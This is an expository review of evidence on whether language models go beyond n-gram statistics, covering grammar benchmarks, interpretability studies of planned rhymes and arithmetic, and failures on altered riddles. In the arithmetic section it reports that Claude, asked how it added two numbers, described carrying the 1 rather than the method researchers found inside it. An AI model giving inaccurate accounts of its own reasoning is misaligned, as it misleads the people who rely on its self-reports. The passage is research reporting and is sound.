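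Agreement with n-gram counts is a poor guide to understanding. A transformer with random weights disagrees with the counts almost everywhere and understands nothing, while a person who completes "absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" agrees with them and may still understand the proverb. Even an ideal predictor would match the counts after common phrases, because counts are accurate there. To learn more, researchers need to test cases where counts yield a wrong prediction or none, or to intervene inside the network.

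### Grammar in unfamiliar sentences

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 pairs of English sentences that differ in one respect, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. A program generated the sentences from templates, and few of them are likely to exist in any corpus. The last column covers limits on how questions can rearrange a sentence, as in "Which bikes is John fixing?" and the ungrammatical "Which is John fixing bikes?"

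| Model | Training tokens | All pairs | Subject-verb agreement | Limits on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram counts | 3.1 billion | 61.2% | 60.3% | 57.2% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 83 million | 69.8% | 80.1% | 46.6% |
| Transformer-XL | 103 million | 69.6% | 76.0% | 48.4% |
| GPT-2 large | about 8 billion | 81.5% | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| Individual people | – | 88.6% | 90.9% | 84.9% |

The LSTM did better overall than the 5-gram model although it was trained on less than 3% as much text, so its advantage cannot come from having seen more phrases. But in the tests of limits on questions, both small networks scored below chance and below the 5-gram model.

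The 5-gram model's accuracy fell by 35 percentage points on average when an adjective was added, as in "Ron saw that nice man" instead of "Ron saw that man", because a three-word sequence is much rarer than a two-word one. The networks lost only 3 to 5 points. When a noun of the opposite number came between subject and verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", GPT-2 lost 22 points and the LSTM lost 20, so these networks were still partly matching the verb to the nearest noun.

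These models are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are best read as a minimum for what transformers can do. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for using template-generated sentences that vary little in structure and have implausible meanings. Success on a few sentence patterns may not carry over to all the ways people use a construction.

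A network might also pass an agreement test by relying on meaning. In "the dogs in the neighbourhood bark", it could use the fact that neighbourhoods don't bark. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, removed this clue by replacing the nouns, verbs and other content words in real sentences with random words of the same grammatical type. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model had to prefer "finds" to "find", with at least three words between the two verbs. The table shows accuracy on the nonsense sentences:

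| Model | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word frequency | 54.1% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| Smoothed 5-gram counts | 52.8% | 43.4% | 61.7% | 56.8% |
| LSTM limited to five tokens | 78.0% | 58.2% | 77.5% | 85.7% |
| LSTM with no limit | 85.5% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 88.8% |

The 5-gram counts did no better than single-word frequencies, as expected when the phrases are new. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) concludes from the networks' success that the networks had learned some of the principles behind agreement. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) goes further and takes this success to show that the networks extract rather abstract rules of syntax.

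In Italian, Hebrew and Russian, most of the improvement over counts came from replacing the 5-gram table with a network that was also limited to five tokens. Removing that limit added only 3 to 8 points. A network can learn that plural nouns tend to go with plural verbs and apply this to words it has never seen together. In English, removing the limit helped about as much as switching to a network, but the English test came from only 41 original sentences. All of these networks are recurrent, so the results show what next-word training can teach a network, but not how transformers do it.

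Gulordava and colleagues mention in a footnote that no model ranked either verb form first in the nonsense sentences. The top predictions were common words that were plausible in that position. Measuring top-1 agreement with an n-gram model would therefore miss this grammatical knowledge, which affects only the order of less likely words.

### Statistics over word classes

The nonsense sentences go back to an argument Noam Chomsky made in 1957. He compared "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colourless". Presumably, neither sentence nor any part of either had ever occurred in English. Chomsky argued that any statistical model would therefore rule out both as equally remote from English, although only the first is grammatical.

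Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that this assumes a model must give unseen sequences a probability of zero. Smoothing avoids that, and so does a bigram model that works through word classes:

P(next word | current word) = Σ P(class | current word) × P(next word | class)

The sum runs over all the classes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the words after "green" belong to a class made up mostly of nouns, and that "ideas" accounts for 1% of that class. The model then gives "ideas" a probability of at least 0.005 after "green", even if the pair never occurs in the corpus. In the reverse order, adjectives might follow "ideas" only 1% of the time, and "green" might account for 2% of the adjectives. If no other class contributes much, the probability of "green" after "ideas" is about 0.0002, or 25 times lower.

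Pereira trained a model with 16 word classes on newspaper text. The training method finds the classes that make the text as predictable as possible, without using labels for nouns or adjectives. The model rated Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times as likely as its reverse. Each sentence has four pairs of neighbouring words, so an average factor of about 21 per pair would produce that ratio. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 16-class model has about 1.6 million probabilities to estimate, compared with 2.5 billion for a full bigram table.

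Pereira's model learns only from the word pairs that an ordinary bigram model counts, so a model's predictions can differ from exact phrase counts simply because it makes better use of pair counts. However, Pereira's model still predicts each word from only the one before it, so it could not make a verb agree with a subject several words back.

### Planned rhymes

Predicting a rhyme requires information from further back in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Counts of what follows "like a starving" would hardly favour "rabbit". The model could have selected the rhyme when it reached the end of the line or before it started the line.

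Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a more readable substitute for Claude's feed-forward layers, containing 30 million features, to trace which features led to each word of a rhyming poem. They then checked the result by changing the activity of those features in Claude itself. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", several words before the rhyme.

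Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model build the line towards "habit" instead. In the carrot poem, injecting a feature for "green", which neither rhymes nor fits the topic, changed the last word only when done at the line break. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, with either "rabbit" or "green" injected, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, with "green" injected, the model followed a first line about the moon's gentle light with "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

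The effect on the words in between is the strongest part of this evidence. A phrase table might well list "like" after "His hunger was", so the output alone would look unremarkable. But the intervention shows that the model's choice of "like" depended on a word it had not yet written. However, Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as success cases. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in about half of the poems.

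Later experiments on open models have found mixed evidence of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes a later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. They argue that finding the future word in the model's activations is not enough, because one could also read future numbers from a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, without any planning.

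In the simplest test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". The right article is "an", because the next word should be "accountant". Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", the more common article, while the 14-billion-parameter version usually chose "an" correctly. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases where a model had failed made "an" more likely.

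The same models planned much less in rhyming couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the altered second line did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line had. The models apparently kept track of the sound and found a suitable word near the end.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, are more confident and call this kind of planning universal after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They removed the first line and the final word of each couplet, then had the model supply that word again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have contained clues to it. Some of the clues may come from the topic. A first line that ends in "night" probably leads to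 a second line about darkness, after which "light" is a likely word whether or not the model planned it. But steering a model towards a different rhyme also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, which topic alone does not explain.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in large models from three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme only in Google's Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of samples from five pairs of prompts. The other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, continued to use the last word of the first line to determine the rhyme. Claude's method of choosing the rhyme in advance is therefore not the only way to write a couplet. But even a model that chooses the rhyme at the end of the second line uses a rule about how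 words sound, which a table of recent phrases does not contain.

### Mental arithmetic

A language model could answer "36+59=" from memory, since there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and many of them occur on the web. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of calculation. Lindsey and colleagues instead traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at 95 and found two main paths:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
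- The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together, these give 95. The second path looks up its result in an addition table, but the entries are for classes of numbers, and the model combines the result with a separate estimate. When the group asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school, rather than the method they had found inside it.

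The same "6 plus 9" feature was active in texts that contain no written sum, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, consistent with 9 + 9 = 18. A phrase table might contain this citation, but it would not connect the citation to a sum, so changing the sum could not change the year.

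A model can also use stored associations and calculation together. Lindsey and colleagues studied a question that Arora and colleagues also used, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a direct path to "Austin" as well as one through "Texas". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the model's answer to "Sacramento".

AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics during 2026. They could not have done this by retrieving stored answers. But the solutions came from whole systems that generate and check a great deal of text, so they are little evidence of how often n-gram counts would have predicted the next token.

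Written reasoning also weakens another of Kambhampati's arguments, that a system which takes the same time over every token cannot be doing principled reasoning. This is because a model can use more tokens on a harder problem. Maar and colleagues reply that a network could do simpler kinds of planning even within a single token, much as people plan ahead when they speak despite being poor planners in general.

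### Familiar phrases in the wrong place

Language models also make the opposite mistake of following a familiar phrase when the prompt calls for something else. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning entry, Memo Trap, asks for a quote ending in the word "heavy" but gives the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were generally more likely to prefer "fonder". GPT-4 scored below chance and below every version of GPT-3. In another entry, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a typo. Small models usually copied the typo, but larger ones corrected it more often.

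The paper attributes this to larger models relying more on what they learned in training when it conflicts with the prompt. "Fonder" is the word a table of long phrases would predict. As a model grows, its predictions can therefore diverge from short n-gram statistics, as the regression studies found, while it becomes more likely to reproduce particular long n-grams.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted a related weakness. Because models learn from the statistics of word sequences, the probability of the right answer should affect their accuracy even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, because the steps are the same whatever the message is. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1, an OpenAI model trained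 to reason before answering, decoded 92% of messages when the answer was very likely text and 47% when it was very unlikely text. It also tended to use more tokens on the unlikely answers.

More recent models still often fail on altered puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions with different answers. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but much worse on the altered versions, often because they gave the original solution. Prompts that encouraged step-by-step reasoning helped but did not close the gap. Error rates on some puzzle collections are inflated because people selected changes that made models fail. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the people who altered the puzzles were told to check that large models still gave the old answer and to try another change if they did not.

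Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, used 30 riddles and a literal version of each. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday and leaves on Friday after a three-day visit, which is possible because Friday is the name of the horse. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, and no trick is needed. The nine models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none of them used extended reasoning:

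| | Original riddles | Literal versions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the literal versions of the riddles, with Gemini 3.1 Pro showing the smallest drop. To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models were more likely to solve riddles they had memorised better (an odds ratio of 1.43, where 1 means no relationship), but less likely to solve the literal versions of those riddles (0.76). This fits Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval well.

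An exact n-gram model does not explain this mistake. The word "Monday" breaks the match with the original riddle, so the longest ending found in a corpus might be little more than "How is that possible?" The model would then draw its continuations from every text that contains the question, few of which involve a horse called Friday. To make this mistake, a model has to recognise the riddle despite the changed word.

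### Four explanations for the disagreement

Random differences between training runs must cause some of the disagreement between transformers and counts, but probably not most of it. If they did, two copies of a model would differ from each other about as much as either differs from the counts. Nguyen's copies differed widely after some phrases, and no single rule could fit them all. But the regression studies suggested that separately trained models share most of what word frequency, 5-grams and similarity leave unexplained. Random errors also cannot explain why networks are better than counts at grammar, since they would push the networks' accuracy towards 50%.

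Another possibility is that transformers use much the same statistics as an n-gram model, but over groups of similar words or meanings. If so, they should outperform exact counts even with a short window, as the five-token network in the agreement tests and tree-grams did. Approximate matches would also explain the riddle mistakes. But deep transformers still did better than tree-grams with the same long window, which suggests that this isn't the complete explanation.

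With enough word classes, one could describe any model perfectly, because a class can be defined by the model's own predictions, such as "all contexts after which this model predicts *rabbit*." Pereira's example is convincing because his model learned its 16 classes from newspaper text, without reference to Chomsky's sentences. A fair test on a transformer would likewise have to fix the classes first and then measure agreement on new text.

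Given induction heads, n-grams in the prompt very likely cause some of the disagreement. If they caused most of it, the disagreement would mostly disappear in short prompts that don't repeat names or phrases. But networks still did much better than 5-gram counts on the grammar tests, which use single sentences in which hardly any phrase occurs twice. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen also gave their models no more than one sentence at a time, and up to half of the variance remained unexplained, much of which prompt n-grams cannot account for.

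The most specific prediction from structured computation is that the network should contain intermediate results, and that changing one should change the output as the calculation implies. The changes from 1995 to 1998 and from Austin to Sacramento are clear examples. The poetry results are less uniform, since most of the open models that Ma and Rui tested did not use the rhyme information at the line break, even where a classifier could read it.

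These explanations overlap. Claude's addition table for last digits is a set of statistics over classes of numbers, and also one step in a longer calculation. Researchers do not yet know how often predicting ordinary text requires such calculations. The interventions cover tasks that researchers chose because they might involve planning or calculation, such as rhymes and sums, while the n-gram comparisons cover everything from commas to the second halves of words. An experiment could disable the features involved in planning or calculation while a model processes ordinary text, and measure how many predictions change at positions where n-gram counts fail.
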